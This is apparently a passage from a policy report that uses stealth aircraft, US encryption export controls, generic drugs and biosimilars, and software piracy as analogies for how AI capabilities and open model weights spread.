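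*Why the Sky is not Falling* (2019), an RSIS commentary by Zoe Stanley-Lockman, a defence researcher in Singapore, takes a more cautious view, arguing that "access does not equal absorption" because armed forces also need talent, data, computing power and a willingness to change how they work. She based this partly on the claim that each algorithm suited only its own purpose and that skilled people had to adapt it. That is much less true of current models, which can do many different jobs without being adapted after download. Her point that armed forces must be willing to change holds up better, since an army that distrusts a model's advice gains little from having it.

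### Stolen drawings and stolen weights

Someone who steals the drawings of a stealth fighter still needs a factory that can build it and workers who can fit its panels to within a fraction of a millimetre, whereas stolen model weights are already the finished product. According to the Gillis, China got 50 terabytes of data and still spent years designing, testing and fixing the J-20. The file for Kimi K3 would fit into that much space about 32 times. Weights also need less precision than a stealth aircraft, since four-bit copies of a model lose little of its ability.

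Stealth is a closer match for AI built into weapons. A drone that finds its own targets needs sensors, flight controls and tests against a real opponent, and a downloaded model supplies none of these. The Gillis expect such weapons to be hard to copy for the same reasons that fighters are. That seems reasonable for advanced combat drones, but cheap drones need less precision and may spread much sooner.

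Like stealth, a hacking capability loses value as the other side improves. By the time a small group can download a model that has it, defenders who used their head start will be harder to attack, but the capability will work as well against a company that fixed nothing as it would have when it first appeared.

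## Did export controls slow the spread of strong cryptography?

Unlike stealth fighters, which need factories, encryption software and trained AI models are files that anyone can copy. The United States tried for decades to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, and its experience is some of the best evidence on whether export controls can hold back software that is this easy to copy.

### What makes a cipher strong

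Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. Designers usually publish the method, or cipher, so that other experts can look for flaws, and security depends on keeping the key secret. A cipher is strong if nobody knows a faster way to break it than trying every key, and there are too many keys to try. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. The table is based on 100 billion guesses a second, roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, built in 1998.

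| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 8 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

### From munition to ordinary product

Until the 1970s, governments did most encryption research in secret. IBM finished a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971, when businesses were starting to want encryption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (updated January 2001), IBM shortened the key to 56 bits after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The shorter version became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break.

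Academics then made encryption practical for people who had not shared a secret key in advance, as senders and recipients previously had to. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a key even if others were listening. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, in which each person publishes one key and keeps a related one private.

Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the government classed nearly all of it as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The department generally allowed the export of commercial products with 40-bit keys. Officials feared that stronger products would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages from American intelligence.

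In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated whether he had broken the export rules but dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program.

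The government relaxed the rules in stages:

| Date | What American companies could export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | 40-bit products in general, and some DES products for banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products if the maker promised to add key recovery within two years, and any key length with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without key recovery, after one review, to all but embargoed or terrorist-supporting countries |
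| January 2000 | Any key length, after a technical review, to private customers in all but seven countries |

Under key recovery, a third party would hold a spare key so that police could read messages without the owner's knowledge. Some controls remained after 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* lists reviews before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption sold to foreign governments and armies.

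### Books, disks and the courts

The rules treated the same code differently in print and on disk. Phil Karn, an engineer, got permission to export a book that contained source code for several ciphers, but the State Department refused to let him export the code on a diskette. He sued and lost. The court accepted that a machine-readable copy would make encryption easier for foreign intelligence targets. It refused to consider his argument that the ciphers were already available abroad, because it regarded that as a question of foreign policy.

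Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had more success for a while. He had written Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code took up less than four printed pages, partly to protest rules that controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short fixed-length output. Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could use a hash function to encrypt messages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, his academic paper and a set of instructions in English. It dropped its claim over the paper after he sued in 1995.

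In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated the right to free speech. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for machines. The dissenting judge thought most people use encryption code to protect their messages, and that exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

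The ruling lasted less than five months, though people sometimes cite this case as the one that ended the controls. The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case, and the government issued looser rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein challenged the new rules too and lost in 2003 because he lacked standing to sue. In April 2000, another appeals court ruled that source code deserves free-speech protection, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

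The lawsuits probably hastened the relaxation, but companies that were losing sales had more political influence. A bill to loosen the controls eventually had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members.

Bernstein's argument would be less useful to someone publishing model weights. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code, which computers run directly and people can hardly read. Weights are more like object code than source code, since nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers. A paper that explains how to train a model has a much stronger claim to protection as speech.

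### How much strong encryption there was abroad

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) provides the best evidence that the controls failed. The team updated a survey begun in 1993 by posting requests on internet mailing lists and searching the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, compared with 656 from 29 countries in the previous count in December 1997. They found the additional 149 products in three weeks.

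At least 167 of the products, only about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES, but a buyer needed just one. The researchers bought and tested some foreign products over the years and judged them about as good as American ones on average.

Foreign companies used the controls in their advertising. JCP, a British firm, told customers that amateurs had broken an American export-strength key in 56 hours. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold software that upgraded American browsers from 40-bit to 128-bit encryption during online banking sessions. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, though encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue.

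The survey's sponsors included Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP at the time. The count still seems sound because the report lists every product, but the list doesn't show how many people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues cite, found that American software still dominated world markets and remained the leading choice where buyers couldn't get strong encryption.

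Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, asked readers of his blog and newsletter to suggest encryption products and received about 600 entries. The team then searched Wikipedia, app stores and software archives for more.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Schneier and colleagues |
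|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 805 | 546 |
| Countries | 35, excluding the US | 55, including the US |
| American products | 963 (counted in 1997) | 304 |
| Foreign share of all products | 41% (in 1997) | 63% |

Both surveys give lower bounds, and their methods differ too much for the totals to show a trend. Schneier and colleagues attribute the drop since 1999 to changes in the software business, and very few of the earlier products were still on their list. The foreign share, which is more informative, was higher 16 years after the relaxation than under the controls, so foreign companies clearly didn't need American restrictions to compete. They already had the skills: ten of the 15 proposals for the successor to DES came from outside the United States, and in October 2000 the American government chose a Belgian one.

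The 2016 survey addressed proposals to make companies build secret police access into their products. Schneier and colleagues argue that such a law would mostly affect people who weren't hiding anything, because careful criminals would switch to a foreign product. In 2014 the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a popular disk-encryption program, abandoned it, and at least three groups, in France, Germany and Tanzania, continued it from the published code. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phone calls, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland the same year.

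### What the controls delayed

The controls did affect ordinary products. American browsers dominated the market, and their export versions had 40-bit encryption until the rules changed. Someone in Paris who relied on the browser's built-in encryption therefore had weak protection from the mid-1990s to 2000, unless their bank's software made up for it. Companies also complained that making separate versions for Americans and everyone else was impractical. The 1996 government study accepted that the controls might have discouraged American producers from improving security at all. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. The group had an interest in saying so, but it was probably right about mass-market software.

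Weak encryption also remained available after the rules ended. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on a cipher. In 2015, many servers still accepted the export versions, including public-key methods with 512-bit numbers. (These methods need much longer keys than those in the table because attackers can work on the underlying mathematical problem instead of guessing the key.) An attacker on the connection could change the browser's request to ask for the export version, break the weak key and read the traffic.

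Security researchers disclosed two such attacks that year. Bassill (2015), a security specialist, explains on his blog that FREAK, announced in March, exploited export-grade RSA, and Logjam, announced in May, exploited export-grade Diffie-Hellman. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the Logjam paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that the team could attack 80 per cent of the servers that still supported the export version, because these all used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. The controls were not the only cause, since programmers had had 15 years to remove the export option, but nobody would have built it without them.

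Outsiders can't easily judge whether the benefits of the controls outweighed their drawbacks. The controls were meant to let American intelligence keep reading foreign messages, and the NSA doesn't publish what it would have missed without them.

### Having encryption and using it

Most people didn't use strong encryption even when they could. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people, all experienced with email, 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message with PGP. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. The participants had trouble understanding what the different keys were for. Export rules had nothing to do with these failures, since anyone with an internet connection could get PGP by then.

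Encryption was still far from universal on the web long after the controls eased. According to data from the Firefox browser, about 40 per cent of page loads used an encrypted connection at the end of 2015, some twenty years after browsers first offered it and 15 years after the controls eased. The share reached 77 per cent by the end of 2018. Website owners used to have to buy and install a certificate, but from December 2015 a non-profit, Let's Encrypt, gave certificates away and automated the work. Browsers also began to warn users about unencrypted sites.

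Determined users could get strong encryption from 1991, most foreign users of American browsers could get it in 2000, and most web traffic was encrypted only from about 2017. The export controls can explain only the middle date. For a small group that wants a dangerous AI capability, the relevant date is 1991, because such a group will put up with inconvenient software. AI models may also be less inconvenient to use, since people can give them instructions in ordinary language.

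### The case for comparing AI with cryptography

Felix Choussat, who writes about AI and national security, argued in 2025 that cryptography is usually a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. In his account, governments controlled encryption only while it was expensive. In 1943, the US Navy paid $50,000 each (about $1 million today) for its codebreaking machines. The RSA encryption method was public from the late 1970s, but consumers didn't have computers fast enough to run it until the early 1990s, and the wait nearly bankrupted the company selling it. Once computers were cheap, people could spread the software over the internet despite the export rules.

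Choussat expects AI to spread the same way, because models are also easy to copy, commercially valuable and getting cheaper to train, and some developers believe in publishing them. He concludes that dangerous capabilities will spread unless governments step in.

### Four pages of code

The comparison with cryptography works very well for published model weights, because nobody can recall them, just as nobody could recall PGP. Copying weights is more reliable than rewriting a cipher from a paper, because a programmer can make a mistake that leaves the encryption easy to break.

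A description of a cipher contains nearly everything a competent programmer needs to write a working version on an ordinary computer. Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption algorithm, while he was a student. Controls on hardware could not have stopped a programmer abroad from writing encryption software. By contrast, someone with a paper on training a frontier model still needs thousands of chips, so chip controls can delay a rival developer.

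AI model weights are far larger than the encryption source code that was exported as printed books. Printing Kimi K3's 1.56 TB file as text would take about a billion pages at 3,000 characters a page, but anyone who wants to send the file abroad can upload it.

Encryption also had many more possible suppliers than frontier AI does. Hoffman and colleagues counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, far too many for any agreement to bind, while only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. An American ban on publishing weights would fail much as the encryption controls did, because people could download Chinese models instead. The international ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would be more practical, at least until training became much cheaper.

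### Protecting oneself and attacking others

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. A gang that encrypts its messages can hide its plans, which makes police work harder, but the encryption doesn't break into anyone else's computer. An AI model that can attack a corporate network will do so for whoever runs it, unless safeguards stop it. Choussat himself argues that if cheap computers had made it easier to break codes than to protect messages, governments would have been right to restrict the methods, and the researchers who published them would have been reckless.

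Delay therefore has a different value in the two cases. The controls left ordinary people exposed for as long as they kept 40-bit browsers in use, with little publicly known benefit. A one-year delay in releasing a model that is good at hacking gives defenders a longer head start, but it also leaves them without an open model that they could run privately during that year to look for their own weaknesses.

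Schneier and colleagues' conclusion about criminals also has to change for AI. They could accept that a few careful criminals would always get strong encryption, because the alternative was to weaken everyone's security, and those few could only hide their own communications. A few careful people with a model that could help design a dangerous virus could harm millions.

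## Why are generic pills easier to copy than biosimilars?

A rival can learn nearly everything it needs to copy an ordinary pill from the pill's chemical formula, much as a programmer can copy a cipher from its published description. Biologic drugs are so complicated that a rival can only make something very similar, called a biosimilar. American law has a separate route to market for each kind of copy, so comparing the two shows how much a product's spread depends on whether people can copy it exactly.

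### Two kinds of drug

Most pills contain a small molecule, which chemists build through a series of reactions. Aspirin, for example, has 21 atoms. Its structure is public, and any competent chemist who follows a suitable recipe gets the same molecule. A generic has the same active ingredient in the same dose as the brand-name drug, though the colouring and fillers can differ.

A biologic is a large molecule, usually a protein, that living cells produce. One of the best-selling is AbbVie's Humira (adalimumab), an antibody of roughly 20,000 atoms that treats rheumatoid arthritis and other immune diseases. The sequence of its building blocks is public, so a rival can put the matching gene into its own cells. But the cells also fold the protein and attach chains of sugar to it, and the result varies with the cell line, the nutrients and the temperature. AbbVie keeps its cell line and the details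 of its process secret.

A rival's version is therefore a biosimilar. According to JD Supra's *FDA Moves to Streamline Biosimilar Development*, American law requires it to be "highly similar" to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency. The original also varies a little from batch to batch, so the Canadian regulator's definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Health Canada Finalizes Biosimilar Guidance*, compares a biosimilar with the original's range of variation.

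Small molecules are easy to copy only if chemists know exactly what is in the product. Premarin, a hormone treatment that went on sale in 1942, is a mixture of oestrogens from the urine of pregnant mares. In 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve synthetic generics of it because nobody had fully identified its active ingredients.

### What a generic maker has to prove

Since 1984, generic makers have been able to file an abbreviated application that relies on the original company's evidence that the drug is safe and effective. They have to show that they can make the drug reliably and that their version is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same amount of drug to the body at the same rate.

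In a typical study, two dozen or more healthy volunteers take the brand-name drug on one occasion and the generic on another, in random order. Researchers measure the drug in their blood over several hours and compare total exposure and peak concentration. For each measure, they calculate the ratio of generic to brand and a 90 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation. The whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 per cent.

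Suppose there are 24 volunteers, and the same person's blood levels vary by about 20 per cent from one occasion to the next. The interval is then

ln(ratio) ± 1.717 × 0.198 × √(2/24) = ln(ratio) ± 0.098

where 0.198 is the 20 per cent variation on a logarithmic scale and 1.717 is the statistical multiplier for a 90 per cent interval with this many people. If the generic's measured ratio is 95 per cent, the interval runs from 86 to 105 per cent and the generic passes. If the ratio is 88 per cent, the interval runs from 79.8 to 97.1 per cent and the generic fails, even though 88 is well inside the limits. The rule therefore doesn't let generics differ from the brand by 20 per cent, as people sometimes assume. When FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 such studies from 1996 to 2007, total exposure differed by an average of about 3.6 per cent.

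Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the copy, whereas in Epoch AI's comparisons of open and closed models it counts in favour of the open model. The measured lags would therefore be longer if open models had to prove equivalence as generics do.

### What a biosimilar maker has to prove

A biosimilar also has an abbreviated route, which Congress created in 2010, but it requires much more evidence. Until recently an applicant usually went through three stages:

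1. Laboratory comparison. Analysts measure the structure, purity, sugar chains and biological activity of the biosimilar and of many batches of the original.
2. Studies of what the body does with the drug, or pharmacokinetics. Volunteers or patients receive one of the products, and researchers compare blood levels and check for immune reactions.
3. A comparative efficacy trial. Patients with the disease receive either the biosimilar or the original, and doctors compare how well they do.

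The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that a generic took three to five years and $1 million to $5 million to develop, and that a biosimilar would take eight to ten years and $100 million to $200 million. The biosimilar estimate has held up fairly well. *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports the FDA commissioner's figure of $40 million for the average cost of the second stage, about 30 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about $133 million.

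| | Generic | Biosimilar |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant shows | Same ingredient, equivalent blood levels | High similarity, no meaningful clinical difference |
| Development cost | $1–5 million | $100–200 million |
| Development time | 3–5 years | 8–10 years |
| Legal exclusivity for the original | 5 years | 12 years |
| Products approved by October 2025 | More than 30,000 | 76 |

The last row comes from an announcement in which the FDA also said that only about 10 per cent of the biologics due to lose patent protection in the next decade had a biosimilar in development. A company can afford to spend $3 million to copy a drug with modest sales, but few would spend $133 million. Generics now fill about 90 per cent of American prescriptions, up from 19 per cent in 1984, when Congress stopped requiring their makers to repeat the original trials.

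Biosimilars are still cheap to develop compared with new drugs, which cost somewhere between $1 billion and $2.6 billion on average once failures are included. The maker of a biosimilar already knows that the drug works, and an AI developer gets a similar head start from seeing a rival's results.

### Dropping the patient trial

In October 2025, in its draft guidance *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025), the FDA proposed to stop expecting the efficacy trial for many biosimilars. Koblitz (2025), in *The Tests They Are A-Changing*, gives the conditions under which a company should consider skipping it:

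- Both products come from clonal cell lines (cells descended from a single ancestor), are highly pure, and are easy to characterise in the laboratory.
- Scientists generally understand how the measurable features of the original relate to its effect on patients, and the laboratory comparison covers those features.
- A study of blood levels is feasible and clinically relevant.

Koblitz, a lawyer, complains that the draft gives companies little help in working out whether a particular product qualifies.

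The FDA reasons that laboratory tests now detect differences between a biosimilar and the original better than trials do. If 60 per cent of patients respond to the original and 57 per cent respond to a slightly weaker biosimilar, a trial would need about 4,200 patients in each group, far more than biosimilar trials normally enrol, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory potency test could detect the weakness in an afternoon.

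The FDA says the trials take one to three years and cost $24 million on average. According to FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs*, the agency also estimates that streamlining them could save a company up to $150 million and two to four years. The $150 million saving can't be typical, since it exceeds the total cost implied by the commissioner's numbers. At $24 million, the trial is a little under a fifth of that total, so skipping it helps but leaves a biosimilar far more expensive than a generic.

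The FDA had already waived the efficacy trial for a biosimilar of Stelara, an antibody for psoriasis and bowel disease, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA's fast-evolving biosimilar and interchangeability frameworks* describes. In March 2026 the agency proposed cutting the second stage too, by letting companies compare their product with a version of the original sold abroad. Canada went further in May, finalising guidance under which companies typically don't need an efficacy trial.

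Makers of original drugs mostly have limited objections. Their trade association wants to keep the trial for new and complex products, such as antibodies that carry a chemotherapy drug, according to RAPS (2026), a news service for regulatory specialists. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Action On FDA Bills Ahead Of August Recess* (2026) reports that House and Senate committees approved a bill in July to write the FDA's approach into law. The FDA's recommendations were still drafts in late August, when Schoenthaler's *FAQ* (2026) listed what remained unsettled.

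According to Reason's *Rand Paul's Biosimilar Drug Bill Could Cut Costs, Speed Patient Access* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Rand Paul, argues that no biosimilar has failed to win approval after passing the laboratory and blood-level tests. This is decent evidence that the trial is redundant, though companies may have dropped some doubtful candidates before applying.

### When the law lets a copy in

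The time it takes to develop a copy rarely decides when it goes on sale. After the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it can't accept an application for a generic for five years, or four if the applicant challenges a patent. After it approves a biologic, it can't approve a biosimilar for 12 years. A company can do most of its development during these periods.

Patents usually last longer than these periods. The economist Henry Grabowski and his colleagues found that drugs that first faced generics in 2013 and 2014 had been on the market for an average of between 13 and 14 years. When a brand-name company sues an applicant over a patent, the FDA normally has to delay approving the generic for up to 30 months. Some brand-name companies have also paid rivals to stay out of the market. National Law Review's *New Biosimilar Legislation Addresses Inflation Reduction Act Delay Provision*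 describes a Senate bill that would ban such payments.

Humira is an extreme example of delay by patents. The FDA approved it at the end of 2002, its 12 years of exclusivity ran out at the end of 2014, and its main patent expired in 2016. Amgen won approval for the first American biosimilar of Humira in September 2016. But AbbVie, Humira's maker, held more than 100 other patents, covering things such as dosing and manufacturing, and its rivals agreed in settlements to wait. Europeans could buy biosimilars of Humira from October 2018. Amgen began selling its version in the United States on 31 January 2023, more than six years after it was approved.

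Holland & Knight's *Congress Examines Patent Thickets And Biosimilars; Legislation On The Horizon* (2026) summarises congressional testimony by Rachel Goode, a lawyer at the generic maker Fresenius Kabi. She said companies had fought over 344 patents in the United States, 46 in Canada and 24 in Britain for one set of biosimilars. As a result, she said, those biosimilars were delayed by nearly three years after the basic patents expired in the United States, compared with five to seven months abroad. Her company gains from earlier entry, and other witnesses told the committee that multiple patents often protect real inventions.

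Dropping the efficacy trial should therefore increase the number of biosimilars more than it speeds their arrival. The patents on a drug like Humira would still delay a company that could finish its copy three years sooner. But the lower cost might make it worth copying some biologics that nobody is trying to copy now.

### Price and share after entry

Once generics are on sale, they take over quickly. In Grabowski's study, the brand-name drug kept an average of only 12 per cent of sales by volume a year after the first generic arrived. Prices depend on how many companies compete. FDA staff compared generic prices with the brand's price before competition, for drugs that first faced generics between 2015 and 2017:

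| Number of generic makers | Generic price compared with the earlier brand price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% lower |
| 2 | 54% lower |
| 4 | 79% lower |
| 6 or more | More than 95% lower |

Drugs that attract many competitors may differ from other drugs in ways that explain some of this pattern, but the fall is so steep that competition must explain most of it.

Biosimilars take longer and save less than generic pills. Samsung Bioepis (2026), a Korean biosimilar maker, reports in its fourth-quarter review that they reached an average market share of 55 per cent within five years and cut average prices by 54 per cent. Market share varied widely by type of drug. According to AJMC, a journal about managed care, biosimilars in the fast group, which includes cancer and eye drugs, had 81 per cent of their markets after five years, compared with 26 per cent for those in the slow group, which includes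 immune-disease drugs and insulin.

Part of the reason is who chooses the drug. Hospitals and clinics buy most cancer drugs themselves and can switch to cheaper ones. For drugs that patients collect from a pharmacy, the choice depends heavily on pharmacy benefit managers, companies that decide which medicines an American insurance plan covers and negotiate rebates from manufacturers. Pharmacists can usually replace a brand-name pill with a generic without asking the doctor, but can do the same with a biosimilar only if the FDA has designated it interchangeable. That designation has sometimes required an extra study in which patients switch back and forth between the original drug and the biosimilar, though the FDA now generally doesn't recommend such studies.

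### Humira after 2023

By 2024, ten biosimilars of Humira were on the American market, some at a much lower list price. Yet GaBI Online's *Disruptor partnerships grow adalimumab biosimilar market share* (2025) reports that Humira still had 97 per cent of the market in March 2024, 14 months after the first biosimilar went on sale.

Rebates can explain why health plans were slow to switch to biosimilars. In an invented example, a plan pays $80,000 a year per patient for the brand and gets $48,000 back, as long as it gives the brand preferred status. The net cost is $32,000, while a biosimilar costs $20,000. If the plan prefers the biosimilar, it loses the rebate and pays the full $80,000 for every patient who stays on the brand. Switching then saves money only if more than 80 per cent of patients move, so a plan might do nothing for a year and then drop the brand altogether.

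CVS Caremark, one of the largest benefit managers, removed Humira from its main lists of covered drugs on 1 April 2024, and other large managers had followed by the end of 2025 (Carson, Fournier and Darling, 2026, *Assessing Factors Behind Biosimilar Uptake And Competition*). BioSpace's *AbbVie's Humira Continues to Lose Market Share as Biosimilars Gain Ground* and Center for Biosimilars' *Samsung Bioepis Report Showcases Adalimumab Biosimilar Growth in Market Share* give market share figures for later in 2024, and Samsung Bioepis's (2026) review of the second quarter gives the latest figure.

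| Period | Biosimilars' share of American adalimumab |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | About 3% |
| Spring 2024, after the CVS change | About 18% |
| Late 2024 | 22% |
| February 2026 | 60% |

The last figure is not fully comparable with the others, because in 2026 Samsung Bioepis began to count sales by Quallent, which sells biosimilars under its own label, but still left out a similar CVS business. Sales data show the same trend. *Biosimilars cut into Humira sales and offer savings on costly medicines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that AbbVie's American revenue from Humira fell from $802 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $425 million a year later. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, Humira still accounted for about 57 per cent of spending on adalimumab in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Adalimumab Biosimilar Uptake in US Medicaid*.

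Competition lowered Humira's price well before biosimilars gained much market share. In *Humira Biosimilars*, the economic consultants Blackburn, Stomberg and Jørgensen estimate that the net price of a Humira prescription fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024, when most patients were still taking Humira. Market share in early 2024 therefore understated the effect of biosimilars.

Patients don't always gain from switching to a biosimilar. *Payer-Driven Adalimumab Biosimilar Switches Cut Patients' Copay Aid* (Jeremias, 2026) reports that AbbVie offers up to $14,000 a year towards a patient's share of the cost of Humira, while the biosimilar makers that publish a limit offer about $1,200 to $3,000.

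### Which kind of copy is a model?

Downloaded model weights match the original bit for bit, whereas a generic drug can differ from the brand in its fillers and by a few per cent in blood levels. The nearest medical equivalent to downloaded weights is an authorised generic, which is the brand-name company's own product under another label. A compressed model is more like an ordinary generic, since it comes from the same weights but scores slightly differently on tests.

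An independently trained model looks more like a biosimilar than a generic pill. It gets similar scores to the original but is different inside, and its developer doesn't know exactly how the first company made the original. A biosimilar is much closer to its original, though, because its maker starts from the protein's published sequence and can examine the original with laboratory instruments. A developer trying to match a closed model can't see its weights and often doesn't know how large it is.

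A rival drug for the same disease may be a better comparison. Several companies sell statins, for example, which are different molecules but lower cholesterol in the same way. Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette found in 2004 that the median time between the first and second drugs in a new class reaching the market fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years by the late 1990s. They concluded that companies were mostly racing each other, because many of the later drugs were already in development before the first one reached the market.

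The short lags between AI models, such as DeepSeek's behind OpenAI's o1, probably have a similar cause. If so, a forecaster can infer from a short lag that several companies were working on the same thing, but can infer much less about how long a company starting from scratch would take.

Distilling an AI model resembles making a biosimilar. Biosimilar makers buy many batches of the original drug, measure them, and adjust their own cells and process until their product falls within the same range. A developer who distils a model also works from measured behaviour, but trains the new model directly on the original's answers, which avoids much of the trial and error.

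Some brand-name companies used to refuse to sell generic makers the samples they needed for testing. Since 2019, American law has let generic and biosimilar makers sue to get samples on reasonable terms. AI companies, by contrast, can close an imitator's accounts. Generic and biosimilar makers have the equivalent of unlimited access to the AI model an imitator learns from, so their record is weak evidence of how imitators fare when the original company can cut them off.

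The FDA's case for dropping the efficacy trial also doesn't carry over to AI. It depends on scientists knowing which measurable features of a protein matter to patients. Anyone can inspect an open model's weights, but nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do. Testers have to run the model, which is the equivalent of the patient trial. Two models that match on every test could still behave differently on a task the testers left out.

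### Dates, approval and factories

For a forecaster, the largest difference between drugs and AI is that the law sets the earliest date most generics can be sold. An analyst who knows a drug's patents and the settlements over them can often predict that date years ahead. No law reserves an AI capability for its first developer, so the timing depends on when another developer trains an equivalent model and whether they publish it. The 12 years of exclusivity for a biologic is therefore not a useful estimate of how long an AI capability takes to spread.

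A government could try something similar for dangerous capabilities by forbidding anyone to publish the weights of a model with a given capability until, say, a year after the first closed model had it. Network defenders would then know how long they had to prepare. But exclusivity works for drugs because the FDA has to approve each product and pharmacies sell what it approves, whereas a developer can upload weights without anyone's approval. The rule would so need the same international agreement as an outright ban, though countries might accept a delay more readily.

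Approval also gives buyers a reason to trust a copy. A doctor can prescribe a generic without testing it, because the FDA has checked it and can inspect the factory. CAISI tests some open models, but it doesn't license them, and it can't stop a host from running a badly compressed copy. The lack of approval probably slows careful organisations such as hospitals and banks more than the small group, which can test whether the model does what it wants.

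Every dose of a drug also has to be manufactured. Samsung Bioepis interviewed an American wholesaler who said that up to a quarter or more of its biosimilars were in short or restricted supply on a given day. A model's weights can't run short, but the chips to run them can, so the price table for generics is a poor guide to what open models will cost to use. A brand-name pill often sells for many times what it costs to make, so competitors can cut the price by 95 per cent and still make money. Hosts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 have to pay for computing on every answer, which leaves them less room to cut prices unless Moonshot's own margin is very large. Most of them matched Moonshot's price on the day of the model's release, though one day is too short a time to judge.

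## How quickly is commercial software copied, imitated and put to use?

Commercial software can be copied without a regulator's approval or a factory, so it should be a closer match for AI models than medicines are. People can copy a program in minutes, but they may take years to write an equivalent and decades to make full use of it. A forecast for AI depends heavily on which of these speeds the forecaster uses.

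### Unlicensed copies

For decades companies sold programs on disks, and anyone who borrowed a disk could install the program without paying. The usual figures for how often people did this come from BSA, a software trade group, and the market research firm IDC. In 2007 they put the unlicensed share of software on personal computers in China at 82 per cent. For 2013 they gave 19 per cent for North America and 29 per cent for Western Europe, according to eWeek's *Unlicensed Software Least Prevalent in North America*. The worldwide figure for 2017 was 37 per cent, according to Revenera, which helps software makers find unlicensed users.

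BSA explains that IDC estimates how many programs people installed in a year and subtracts the number they got legally to find how many were unlicensed. It works out the legal number by dividing the value of the software market by an average price. Suppose people in one country installed 10 million programs and spent $315 million at an average of $50 each. They got 6.3 million legally, so 37 per cent were unlicensed. If the true average price was 10 per cent lower, at $45, they got 7 million legally and the unlicensed share falls by seven percentage points to 30 per cent.

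IDC also surveyed users in only 32 countries for the 2017 study and used their answers to estimate the number of programs per computer in more than 70 other economies. BSA's members gain from high estimates, and its $46.3 billion figure for the commercial value of unlicensed software is calculated by pricing every copy as an average purchase. These problems can't explain a gap as large as the one between 82 per cent and 19 per cent, but a change of a few points means little.

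The same programs were just as easy to copy in North America as in China, so the difference in rates must come from incomes, law enforcement and habit. In the 2013 survey, users gave fear of malware as their main reason for avoiding unlicensed software. The rates therefore measure how many people chose to copy, and we can infer little from them about how quickly a determined person could have done so.

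### EternalBlue

The dates of EternalBlue's spread are easy to check. EternalBlue was a Windows exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used it for five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, which cites the Washington Post. Then a group called the Shadow Brokers published it.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days from the leak |
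|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for the flaw | 31 before |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 0 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 28 after |

The first two dates come from Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018) and the third from the security company mnemonic (2017). WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread on its own from one computer to the next and reached 150 countries. Before WannaCry, attackers had used another leaked tool to infect more than 400,000 computers, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

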